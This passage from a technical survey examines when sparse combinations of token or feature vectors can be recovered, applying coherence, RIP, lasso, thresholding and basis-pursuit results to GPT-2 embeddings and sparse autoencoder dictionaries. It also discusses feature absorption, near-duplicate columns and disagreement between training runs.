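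Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, added Gaussian noise and drew the support at random as well. They decoded with the lasso, which minimises half the squared error in h plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The coherence must be at most of order 1/ln n, and k at most a constant times n/(‖W‖² ln n). With high probability, the lasso then recovers the exact support if every active coefficient exceeds 8σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. For GPT-2's dimensions this threshold is 37σ, or 1.3 times the typical length of the whole noise vector, whatever k is, whereas the uniform guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit required 5.9 times the noise length for k = 2 with random directions.

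Candès and Plan also constructed a sparse vector on which the lasso fails. Their dictionary has 511 columns in 256 dimensions, each a single spike or a wave, and its coherence is only 0.088. A constant signal can be represented with 16 spikes and 8 waves, but the lasso selects all 256 spikes. Low coherence is therefore not enough to extend the theorem to every vector.

A second construction shows the damage from near-duplicates, using many separate pairs of columns, each pair with a cosine of 1 − ε, and active coefficients of ±1/ε. If both columns of a pair are active with opposite signs, their contributions nearly cancel. The inner product of the exact signal with each column is then only ±1, which the lasso treats as noise even though the coefficients are very large. With about 2√n active columns among n, the probability of at least one such pair is about 63%.

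### One-step thresholding

The cheapest decoder computes Wᵀh once and keeps the columns whose inner products with h exceed a threshold in absolute value. Let a_max and a_min be the largest and smallest absolute values of the active coefficients. By the same reasoning as in the earlier proof for orthogonal matching pursuit, the inner product of h with an active column has an absolute value of at least a_min − (k − 1)μa_max, and with an inactive column at most kμa_max. Some threshold separates the two groups if

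a_min > (2k − 1)μ a_max.

With equal coefficients, this condition reduces to (2k − 1)μ < 1, and with unequal ones it is stricter. At μ = 0.221, thresholding is guaranteed to recover two active features only if the weaker is at least 0.663 times as large as the stronger. Orthogonal matching pursuit has no such requirement when h is exact, because it subtracts the strong features before selecting the weak ones.

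The typical case is again much better. Suppose ten features have value 1 and their directions are random in 768 dimensions. The inner products of h with the inactive columns have a standard deviation of √(10/768) = 0.114, so the largest of the 50,247 is typically about 0.5. The smallest inner product with an active column is about 0.83, so thresholding usually finds all ten features. It would miss an eleventh feature with value 0.3, because some inactive columns would have larger inner products.

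Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, proved an average-case guarantee for this decoder. They assume a uniformly random support but allow any signs and values. Besides μ, they use the average coherence ν. To compute ν, one averages the signed cosines of each column with all the others and takes the largest of these averages in absolute value. Their conditions on the matrix are

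μ ≤ 0.1/√(2 ln n) and ν ≤ μ/√d.

If μ is of order 1/√d and the active coefficients have similar sizes, thresholding finds the exact support with high probability up to k of order d/ln n. If the sizes vary, with high probability it still selects only active columns and misses only features that are weak compared with the average or the noise. Thresholding can succeed even when the active columns are linearly dependent, because finding a support is easier than finding the coefficients.

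These conditions are easy to compute, but no matrix of GPT-2's shape meets them. With 50,257 columns, μ must be at most 0.0215, which is below the Welch bound of 0.0358. Random directions would need about 83,000 dimensions to meet this limit. Bajwa and colleagues report that simulations suggest their constants are conservative. The average coherence, ν, is still informative because it measures the effect of a shared component. In GPT-2 small, the mean cosine of 0.270 implies that ν is at least 0.270, whereas the condition would allow at most 0.036 even with μ = 1. Subtracting the mean column removes nearly all of this average coherence.

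### Assumptions that features may break

The table lists what each theorem assumes, with p for the allowed probability of failure.

| Result | Support | Coefficients | Matrix and sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tropp, uniqueness | Any well-conditioned one | Continuously distributed | μ²k < 1/2 |
| Tropp, basis pursuit | Any well-conditioned one | Random signs | 8μ²k ln(2n/p) ≤ 1 |
| Candès and Plan, lasso | Uniformly random | Random signs | μ of order 1/ln n, k of order n/(‖W‖² ln n) |
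| Bajwa and colleagues, thresholding | Uniformly random | Any signs, similar sizes | μ ≤ 0.1/√(2 ln n), ν ≤ μ/√d |

Real text violates the assumption of uniform supports because related words occur together and tend to have similar vectors. For this reason, Arora and colleagues (2018) rejected statistical RIP as an explanation of their results on summed word vectors. Candès and Plan noted a similar problem with images, whose large coefficients tend to be at low frequencies. They expected similar theorems to hold for other random models but did not prove any.

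Token counts and the activations of most sparse autoencoders are never negative, so they violate the assumption of random signs. If the cosines are mostly positive too, interference adds up instead of cancelling. With GPT-2 small's mean cosine of 0.270 and ten active tokens at value 1, the inner product of h with an inactive column averages 2.7, compared with zero if the signs were random.

The condition on ‖W‖ also fails for GPT-2 small, whose shared component makes ‖W‖² at least 0.27n. Candès and Plan's limit on the number of active tokens is then at most a third of their unspecified constant. Such constants are usually well below 1, and if this one is, the theorem doesn't cover even one active token. Whitening brings ‖W‖² close to n/d but usually leaves near-duplicates close together.

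### What nonnegative coefficients add

Knowing the signs of the entries can also help. If they are all nonnegative, a decoder can reject every solution with a negative entry. In the tetrahedron, every solution of Wa = h has the form a + t(1, 1, 1, 1). If a is nonnegative and has at least one zero entry, a negative t would make that entry negative, and a positive t would increase the sum. Minimising the sum over nonnegative solutions therefore recovers every nonnegative vector with up to three active features, even though the matrix's uniform guarantee for signed vectors stops at one.

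A theorem of Donoho and Tanner, which Arora and colleagues use, concerns the convex hull of all the columns and the origin, the smallest convex body that contains them. Nonnegative basis pursuit recovers every nonnegative vector with support S if and only if the columns in S are the corners of a face of this hull. In the pentagon, neighbouring features are the ends of an edge, so the method recovers their mixtures. It does not recover all mixtures of non-neighbours, because the diagonal joining them runs through the interior.

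If no columns are in special position, the face condition is equivalent to the existence of a vector g with

g · wᵢ = 1 for every i in S, and g · wⱼ < 1 for every other j.

The plane g · x = 1 then touches the body only at the face. Such a g guarantees recovery. Let a′ be any nonnegative solution. Since no g · wᵢ exceeds 1, the sum of the entries of a′ is at least g · Wa′ = g · h, which equals the sum of the entries of a. If a′ has a nonzero entry outside S, its sum is strictly larger than that of a. Otherwise a′ equals a, because the columns in S are independent.

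For neighbours 1 and 2 in the pentagon, g points midway between them and has length 1.236. Its inner products with the other three vectors are −0.382, −1.236 and −0.382, all below 1, so the condition holds. For vectors 1 and 3, g has to point along vector 2 with length 3.236, so g · w₂ is also 3.236 and the condition fails.

Finding g is a convex problem with 768 unknowns for GPT-2 small, and a single solution works for every set of positive values on the support. Unlike the uniform tests, this test can succeed on a support full of similar words. Two columns with a cosine of 0.95 can both be corners of the body with an edge between them, and a plane may easily separate a group of related columns from the rest.

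A shared component is useful here. If every column has the same positive component c along a unit vector u, the entries of every solution sum to u · h/c. Nonnegative basis pursuit minimizes this sum, so whenever it is guaranteed to recover a, a is the only nonnegative solution, sparse or dense.

### Recovering words from summed vectors

Arora and colleagues ran this kind of test on word vectors in 2018. They used documents from two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB. The IMDB documents are on average more than ten times as long as the short passages in SST. They summed the word vectors in each document, gave the sum to basis pursuit, and compared the words it returned with the words in the document. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of returned words that are correct with the share of the document's words that are recovered. One set of vectors was trained on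 Amazon product reviews with an objective called SN, which is similar to GloVe's. For comparison, they also used random vectors with entries of equal size and random sign.

They expected trained vectors to do worse than random ones, since training pushes the vectors of similar words together and so violates both incoherence and the RIP. But in tests on 200 documents from each collection, with dimensions from 50 to 1,600, the trained vectors needed only half as many dimensions as random ones for near-perfect recovery. At 300 dimensions, normalised GloVe and word2vec vectors matched random vectors on the short passages and beat them on the long reviews.

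The advantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues replaced real documents with randomly picked words. At 200 dimensions, trained vectors gave better recovery than random ones for real documents but worse recovery for the random word sets. Training therefore seems to improve recovery for words that occur together and worsen it for unusual combinations. Word frequency may explain part of the difference, since the random sets would consist mostly of rare words if they were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

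Recovery from trained vectors depended on the choice of decoder. Arora and colleagues measured how many of 500 documents each of four decoders recovered perfectly. Basis pursuit did well with or without a nonnegativity requirement. Ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit did poorly, probably because it depends on low coherence. A version that discards negative values at each step did almost as well as basis pursuit on SN vectors but quite poorly on GloVe. Testing GloVe with only these two versions of orthogonal matching pursuit would have wrongly suggested that the vectors had lost the documents' words, which basis pursuit could recover.

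Arora and colleagues also searched for the plane described above and found that it existed more often for trained vectors than for random ones. They attribute this to words from the same document having similar vectors, which makes them easier to separate from the rest of the vocabulary. They consider this explanation incomplete because basis pursuit recovers the right words even when some of them have a small or negative inner product with the summed vector and absent words are closer to it.

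These experiments used vectors from before the transformer era. Khodak's thesis, *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (2018), developed them further, and *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) used the same task to compare recovery algorithms. The results may not hold for a transformer's token matrix, which is trained for a different purpose. But the test needs only a matrix and some text, so anyone can repeat it on a current model.

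### A test protocol

Start with the matrix in the form that the recovery problem requires, with excluded tokens and any transformation on record. For each k from 1 up to the point where every decoder fails, draw three kinds of support:

1. Choose k columns uniformly at random.
2. Take k distinct tokens that occur together in a passage of real text.
3. Take k tokens from k different documents. This preserves word frequencies but removes most of the relation between the words.

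A difference in success rate between the second and third kinds of support is due to words occurring together, while a difference between the first and third is mostly due to frequency. With 500 supports of each kind, the standard error of each success rate is at most about 2.2 percentage points. If recovery succeeds on all 500 supports of one kind, the true failure rate for that kind is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

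The coefficients should match the intended use. For a bag of words, they are the counts. For the features of a sparse autoencoder, they can be resampled from recorded activations, since equal values would hide the failures of thresholding. Adding random signs in a separate run shows how much of the result depends on nonnegativity. The test then computes h = Wa, first without noise and then with Gaussian noise of several magnitudes. If h stands for an autoencoder's reconstruction, adding real reconstruction errors is also useful, because they may point towards particular columns.

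Run several decoders on the same vectors, because each fails for different reasons.

| Decoder | Work per vector for GPT-2's vocabulary | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step thresholding | 39 million multiplications | Misses weak features beside strong ones |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | About k times as many | Keeps an early wrong choice |
| Basis pursuit | A linear program | Finds a denser solution with a smaller sum |
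| Nonnegative basis pursuit | A linear program with half as many unknowns | Gives wrong answers if a has negative entries |

The test includes repeating every step with random unit columns of the same d and n, using the same supports and coefficients. Without this comparison, a success rate of 60% at k = 40 is hard to interpret. The main result is a curve for each decoder and kind of support, showing the share of vectors whose exact support the decoder recovers at each k.

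It is also useful to examine the failures. If basis pursuit returns a vector with a smaller sum than the true one, the method has failed on that input. If the sum is larger, the solver stopped too early. If any decoder returns a different vector with k or fewer nonzero entries that reproduces an exact h, h doesn't determine the sparse vector, and a better algorithm would not help. Confusions between near-duplicates such as "cat" and "Cat" should be counted separately.

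### Results that mislead

The score has to compare the recovered support or coefficients with the true ones. A small error in reconstructing h is no evidence of recovery, because a combination of 768 columns can reproduce even pure noise in 768 dimensions.

Average word scores can be much higher than exact recovery rates. If a decoder finds each of 20 words independently with 95% probability, it finds all 20 in only 36% of documents. Averaging over documents of different lengths also hides the value of k at which recovery fails.

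Some set-ups give the decoder information it would not have in practice, such as the true k, a threshold tuned on the test vectors, or a cutoff for tiny coefficients chosen after seeing the results. Unequal column lengths cause a different error by biasing basis pursuit. In the 2018 experiments, SN vectors were the only trained vectors that worked well without normalisation.

The supports used to test an autoencoder's dictionary usually come from its own encoder. If the encoder rarely activates two similar features together, these supports will leave out the hardest cases, and the dictionary will look better than it is. Supports drawn uniformly at random also miss most pairs of similar features.

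Successful recovery of an h that the researcher built as a sparse sum of these columns is not evidence that the model's own activations are sparse sums of them.

### The encoder of a sparse autoencoder

What the field calls the encoder of a sparse autoencoder is a decoder in the sense used here. It multiplies h by a learned matrix, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the encoder's output with the best sparse code that a separate optimisation for each input could find. They call the difference the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the computation for inference over all inputs by learning one fixed rule.

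They prove that the gap cannot be zero if there are more features than dimensions and the encoder has to handle every vector with up to k ≥ 2 active features. This holds even if W satisfies the RIP, which makes recovery possible in principle. The gap arises because all the encoder's values before the nonlinearity are linear functions of the same d numbers, plus offsets.

In the pentagon, for example, nonnegative basis pursuit recovers the mixtures of two neighbouring features. Among these mixtures, feature 1 is active whenever h lies within 72° of w₁, which is a wedge 144° wide. A ReLU encoder activates feature 1 whenever e · h + b is positive, for some vector e and number b, which is a half-plane. No half-plane matches the wedge, so the encoder gets some supports wrong however long it trains.

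The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is, and an encoder may do well on the inputs that actually occur. O'Neill and colleagues point to earlier results that guarantee recovery under narrower assumptions. In experiments mostly using 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features at a time, they compared the standard encoder with a network that has hidden layers, with classical sparse coding, and with a hybrid that keeps the autoencoder's dictionary but optimises the coefficients separately for each input. The more elaborate methods inferred the correct codes substantially better with little extra computation. This setting has only 560 possible supports of size 3, so it is far easier than a real dictionary, for which the amount of computation each method needs could compare differently. But O'Neill and colleagues also trained on GPT-2 activations and found that more expressive encoders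 could yield more interpretable features.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as an approximation to sparse coding whose restricted encoder can miss better codes. An encoder's failure to recover a planted support is therefore no evidence against the dictionary. Running orthogonal matching pursuit or basis pursuit on the same dictionary shows whether the failure comes from the columns or the encoder.

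### Tokens that can never score highest

Choosing one token with an unembedding matrix is simpler than sparse recovery, because the token only needs to have the highest score wᵢ · h. Even this can be impossible for some tokens. If the vector w_t of token t lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, it is a weighted average of some of them, with positive weights that add up to 1. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never exceed all of them, whatever h is.

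This requires vectors of unequal lengths. If all the vectors had length 1 and no two were identical, h = w_t would give token t a score of 1 and every other token a lower score. The test must therefore use the columns without rescaling them. It is otherwise more robust than coherence. Adding the same vector to every column or applying an invertible transformation to all of them doesn't change the answer, because neither operation moves a point into or out of the hull.

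Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that also allows for offsets in the scores. For each token t, a linear program tries to find an h that gives t a higher score than every other token. It also finds the largest ball of such vectors, whose size measures how much room the token has. Running the linear program for a whole vocabulary was too slow, so they run a quick search first. The search starts with h = w_t. If some token i scores higher than t, the search reflects h across the plane on which the two tokens tie, and repeats this until t wins or a fixed number of steps runs out. The linear program then checks only the tokens for which the search failed.

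"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" tested 7 language models and 143 translation models. None of the language models had a token that could never score highest. Thirteen of the translation models had such tokens, but most were rare, noisy vocabulary entries that were unlikely to affect translation quality. Demeter and colleagues had earlier found the problem in small language models, where it began to fade as the embedding dimension grew to 200.

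The models are from 2022 or earlier, but the test works for any unembedding matrix. Passing it is a much weaker requirement than recovery for k = 2. A vocabulary can pass even if many tokens have close neighbours, because each token needs only one h that gives it the highest logit, possibly by a tiny margin. The network may also fail to produce that h, as with Land and Bartolo's under-trained tokens, and a test of the unembedding matrix alone can't detect this.

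## Coherence of dictionaries learned from activations

Anyone can read a model's token vectors from its weights, but researchers have to estimate its feature directions from activations. The recovery conditions discussed so far assume that W is known. When W is an estimate, its coherence also depends on the method that produced it.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its columns

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) adjusts its encoder and its decoder W together to reduce the squared error ‖h − Wa‖² (omitting any constant offset). To keep the coefficients a sparse, ReLU SAEs usually add a penalty proportional to ‖a‖₁, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest values. The ℓ₁ penalty requires the columns of W to have fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the coefficients, without changing Wa.

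For one input, a gradient step moves column wⱼ in proportion to aⱼ(h − Wa). Each column therefore moves towards the part of h that the other columns do not reconstruct on the inputs where it is active. That part may be one of the network's features or a mixture of several.

Suppose a network represents countries with a unit vector p and France with an orthogonal unit vector c. Every mention of France activates both features at value 1, so the activation vector is h = p + c. An SAE with columns p and c needs two active coefficients, with a sum of 2, to reconstruct h exactly. An SAE with columns p and (p + c)/√2 needs only one, with a value of √2. Penalising the sum of the coefficients and limiting the number of active ones therefore both favour the second dictionary. Its columns have a cosine of 0.707, although the network's features have a cosine of 0.

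This is a simple case of what researchers call feature absorption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports it in a synthetic test with 20 concepts, nine of which were subtypes of others. In both ReLU SAEs and a TopK variant that sets the number of active features per batch, the columns learned for subtypes pointed partly in the parent concept's direction. The decoder's coherence is therefore a property of the learned dictionary, which can differ from the network's own features even when reconstruction is perfect.

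### When sparse data determine the dictionary

Data can determine W only up to the order and scale of its columns. Swapping two columns together with their coefficients leaves Wa unchanged, and so does doubling a column and halving its coefficient.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can determine both the matrix and the sparse vectors that generated them, up to reordering and rescaling. Suppose every data vector is exactly Wa for some k-sparse a, and spark(W) > 2k. If the sparse vectors are varied enough, any matrix B with the same number of columns that also reproduces all the data with k-sparse vectors is W with its columns reordered and rescaled. The sparse vectors used with B are then the original ones with their entries correspondingly reordered and rescaled. The theorem does not assume that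 B satisfies the spark condition.

The proof is short for k = 1. Let the data consist of the n columns of W, one for each feature. Each wᵢ must then be a multiple of a single column of B. Two columns of W cannot be multiples of the same column of B, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. The columns of W and B therefore match one to one.

For larger k, the argument compares subspaces. If k data vectors share a support S and are linearly independent, they span the same subspace as the columns of W indexed by S. With enough data vectors for S, at least k of them must also share a support when coded with B, so some k columns of B span this subspace too. Hillar and Sommer then show that if this holds for every S, the individual columns of W and B must match.

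With random coefficients, k + 1 data vectors for each possible support are enough, with probability 1. For 16,384 features, this comes to 403 million vectors for k = 2, 2.9 trillion for k = 3 and about 2 × 10¹⁸² for k = 64. Far fewer can be enough. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, recovered up to 12,288 synthetic directions almost perfectly from a million vectors, each with about 60 active features.

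The other assumptions are harder to satisfy with real activations. The activations must be exactly sparse, the researcher must choose the right number of columns, and the supports must vary. In the France example, c is never active without p, which limits how much the supports vary.

### Why a good fit is not enough

The theorem has two premises: the data came from a suitable W and suitable sparse vectors, and the learned dictionary reproduces the data exactly. A good fit is evidence only that the second premise holds approximately.

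Suppose the network has two orthogonal unit features that are always active together, each with a value between 1 and 2. In the plane of these features, every activation lies between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). An SAE can use these two directions, scaled to unit length, as its columns and reproduce every activation exactly with two nonnegative coefficients. The cosine between these columns is 0.8, while the cosine between the true features is 0. The ℓ₁ norm of the coefficients is also 25% lower than with the true features, so an ℓ₁ training penalty would favor the wrong columns.

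In practice, too, good reconstruction does not guarantee feature recovery. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of activation data and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, one type of SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B shared 2% of its features with this reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Its reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 50 million.

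Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, SAEs trained on all of it and on a random fraction of it converge to the same features. The proof requires assuming that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions share the same features, and more data can't guarantee the second assumption.

### Coherence in trained dictionaries

Two companion papers measured both the coherence of whole dictionaries and the coherence of the columns that an SAE uses together. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used images of handwritten digits, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* used larger vision models and a small language model. Both papers introduced MP-SAE, an autoencoder whose encoder runs matching pursuit, which is like orthogonal matching pursuit but does not refit earlier coefficients.

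For the digits, Costa and colleagues trained dictionaries of 1,000 columns with about 10 active at a time. They computed the Babel function, the largest total absolute cosine between one column and a given number of others, for the whole dictionary and for the columns selected together. MP-SAE's dictionary was more coherent than those of the four standard SAEs, but the sets of columns it selected were less coherent. By both measures, ReLU was the most coherent of the standard SAEs and TopK the least.

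*From Flat to Hierarchical* found the same contrast between MP-SAE and standard SAEs in four vision models, using dictionaries with 25 times as many columns as dimensions. The contrast also held in a four-layer language model trained on short children's stories, where each dictionary had four times as many columns as dimensions and about 100 active features per token.

The difference in encoders explains the contrast. A standard encoder computes all its values from h in one pass, so two similar columns tend to respond to the same inputs and interfere. Training therefore pushes columns towards being nearly orthogonal. In matching pursuit, the residual is orthogonal to the column just selected. If another column has a cosine of 0.95 with the selected one, its inner product with the residual is at most 0.31 times the residual's length. Matching pursuit is therefore unlikely to select near-copies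 one after the other, so the dictionary can contain them with little harm.

The selected columns can have low coherence even when the support is wrong. If two columns are nearly identical, the encoder may pick only one of them each time, and slight noise can change which one it picks.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger dictionary, with 32,000 columns, on the 768-dimensional activations of the vision model DINOv2. It used eight columns per image patch and explained over 88% of the variance. The columns were more coherent than random directions, and much more coherent than a near-optimal arrangement. Most pairs had small cosines, but a minority formed tight clusters. The dictionary's singular values fell off sharply, so its columns were concentrated in some directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that the SAE may place more columns where the activations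 vary most. They had also restricted each column to a weighted average of real activations, so the columns contain any component that the activations share.

Some pairs of columns were almost exactly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. The mutual coherence of such a dictionary is close to 1, although for 32,000 columns in 768 dimensions it could in principle be as low as 0.036. Opposite columns are much less harmful than near-copies if coefficients can't be negative. Adding the same amount to both coefficients leaves Wa unchanged but increases the sum of the coefficients, so nonnegative basis pursuit never uses both columns. An SAE that allows negative coefficients can replace the pair with a single column.

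*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 language-model SAEs for pairs of columns with a cosine above 0.7. A single such pair limits both the coherence and Babel guarantees to k = 1. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter by contribution to total activation had 1.64 times as many of these near-copies as the average active feature. Dropping rarely used columns would therefore not solve the problem.

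Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more favourable assessment using a weaker form of restricted isometry. Their version requires W to nearly preserve the length of every vector whose nonzero entries lie in the combined supports of two independently drawn inputs. They prove that this condition, together with low reconstruction error, densely sampled data and varied supports, makes the sparse vectors nearly unique. They also report that dictionaries learned in practice satisfy the isometry condition.

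However, because the two inputs are independent, any two columns that are ever active can appear in the same union. So for the condition to hold on every possible union, δ must be at least the coherence of the active columns, and one pair of nearly identical columns among them pushes δ towards 1. A test on sampled inputs will usually miss any given pair of rare features, so a low measured δ applies only to typical inputs.

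### Splitting one feature into two near-copies

Consider a dictionary with a coherence of 0.05, which guarantees recovery for k = 10. Let w be one of its columns and u a unit vector orthogonal to all of them. (This is possible if the columns don't span the whole space.) Replace w with

w₊ = 0.995w + 0.1u and w₋ = 0.995w − 0.1u.

The new columns have unit length and a cosine of 0.98, so the dictionary's coherence rises from 0.05 to 0.98 and the guarantee falls to k = 1.

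Suppose the SAE uses w₊ for this feature in news articles and w₋ everywhere else. For an input in which the feature has value 1, the best coefficient is 0.995, and the squared error is 0.01. If the feature accounts for 2% of the activation's squared length, the split increases the squared error by only 0.02% of the activation's squared length. The number of active features stays the same, and the ℓ₁ norm falls slightly.

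In general, if the two copies have a cosine of μ, the split adds (1 − μ)/2 of the feature's squared value to the error. This added error approaches 0 as μ approaches 1, so reconstruction improves as coherence gets worse. Neither the squared error nor the usual sparsity penalties discourage near-copies. Their main disadvantage is that a duplicate takes up a column that could have represented something else, which matters less in a large dictionary.

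Zhang and Wang describe a real pair of this kind in an SAE with about 65,000 columns trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One feature responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". Their columns have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a cosine of 0.21. In the test data, one was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Adding either column to the model's activations on test prompts raised the score of the same next token by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61, and the overall effects on the output had a cosine of 0.94. Still, columns with a cosine of 0.74 could differ meaningfully, so merging them might lose information.

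Near-copies also make the sparse vectors ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. In the example, one encoder could use w₊ for every occurrence of the feature and another could use w₋, with the same error but different supports. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that chooses different supports for a nonzero share of inputs. Two training runs can thus learn the same decoder and still mark different features as active.

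### Dictionary size, sparsity and similarity penalties

A larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several specific ones. Choi and colleagues used their own method, ConSDL, to learn dictionaries for the vision model CLIP, and followed a column associated with golden retrievers. When they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 columns and allowed more features to be active, they found six columns related to the original, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. These had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original column and about 0.5 with one another. The effect depends on the training method, since ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever column at both sizes.

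The type of sparsity penalty also affects coherence. An ℓ₁ penalty can push columns closer together, as in the example of the two features that are always active together. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active columns, so neither dictionary in that example would have an advantage. This may be one reason ReLU dictionaries were more coherent than TopK dictionaries in the handwritten-digit experiment.

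Penalising similarity directly has the clearest effect. ConSDL replaces the learned encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, recomputes the selected coefficients without the ℓ₁ penalty, and penalises high cosines between columns that are active on the same input. With 12,288 columns on CLIP, it produced 5,564 duplicate columns without the similarity penalty and one with it. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the number of duplicates from 3,191 to zero, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.92 to 0.93. The duplicates therefore came from training and were not needed to represent the activations.

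Removing duplicates does not restore a useful uniform guarantee. The retriever columns come from the full method, and their cosines of about 0.5 still limit the coherence guarantee to k = 1, while an average input activates about 128 features. A stronger penalty could lower the coherence further, but it might also push apart columns for features that are similar in the network, which would make the dictionary a less accurate description of the network.

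### When training runs disagree

If activations determined a unique dictionary and training found it, two runs differing only in their random starting weights would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. For each pair of SAEs, they matched features one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

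Two runs shared only 42% of their features. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had a clear interpretation, so they weren't simply noise.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features. Their result means that we can't treat the coherence of one SAE's decoder as the coherence of the network's features, but it doesn't rule out a unique dictionary. Disagreement between two SAEs would be evidence against the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem only if both SAEs reproduced the activations exactly, which they don't. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima.

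Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests show how much of the problem can come from optimisation. They drew random directions in 768 dimensions and activated about 60 per input, so each exact activation had only one 60-sparse representation. The table shows the average cosine between matched true and learned columns when all features are equally common.

| Number of true features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Variance explained by TopK SAE |
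| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 | 0.65 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 | 0.40 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 | 0.40 |

ConSDL recovered the directions almost perfectly in all these cases, so the data contained enough information and the standard SAEs failed to use it. The true dictionaries typically had a coherence of about 0.2, which guarantees recovery only when at most three features are active, far fewer than 60.

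Better optimisation also makes dictionaries learned from real activations more consistent between runs. Across two vision models and two small language models, ConSDL's columns had an average cosine of 0.84 between runs, about 18% above the average of six SAE methods. Its coefficients had a correlation of 0.78 between runs, about 36% above average. MP-SAE, which also uses an iterative encoder, came close to ConSDL on the columns but not on the coefficients. These results support the earlier finding that the standard encoder is too simple to find the best sparse code. Longer training also increased the overlap between runs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

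Part of the disagreement remains, however, and may come from the activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. They counted a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder columns as a match, a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

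The features that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstruction, but together they occupied similar subspaces in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic features confined to few dimensions. The SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual directions.

We would expect this if the activations did not determine the directions within that region, but it isn't proof. In GPT-2, the unstable columns had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, far more than the 128 dimensions that the spark condition requires for 64 active features. Low rank alone therefore doesn't rule out uniqueness. Noise, smaller clusters of nearly dependent columns or imperfect optimisation could each explain why different runs produce different axes.

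The measure of agreement also affects the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses absolute cosines, which count opposite columns as a match. Duplicates can inflate the score. Choi and colleagues found slightly higher agreement between runs without their similarity penalty than with it, but the difference shrank once they removed the duplicates.

Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that the columns are the network's features. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true columns across methods, but the features in those tests were active independently of one another. If two features are always active together, every run with an ℓ₁ penalty could learn the same wrong pair of columns.
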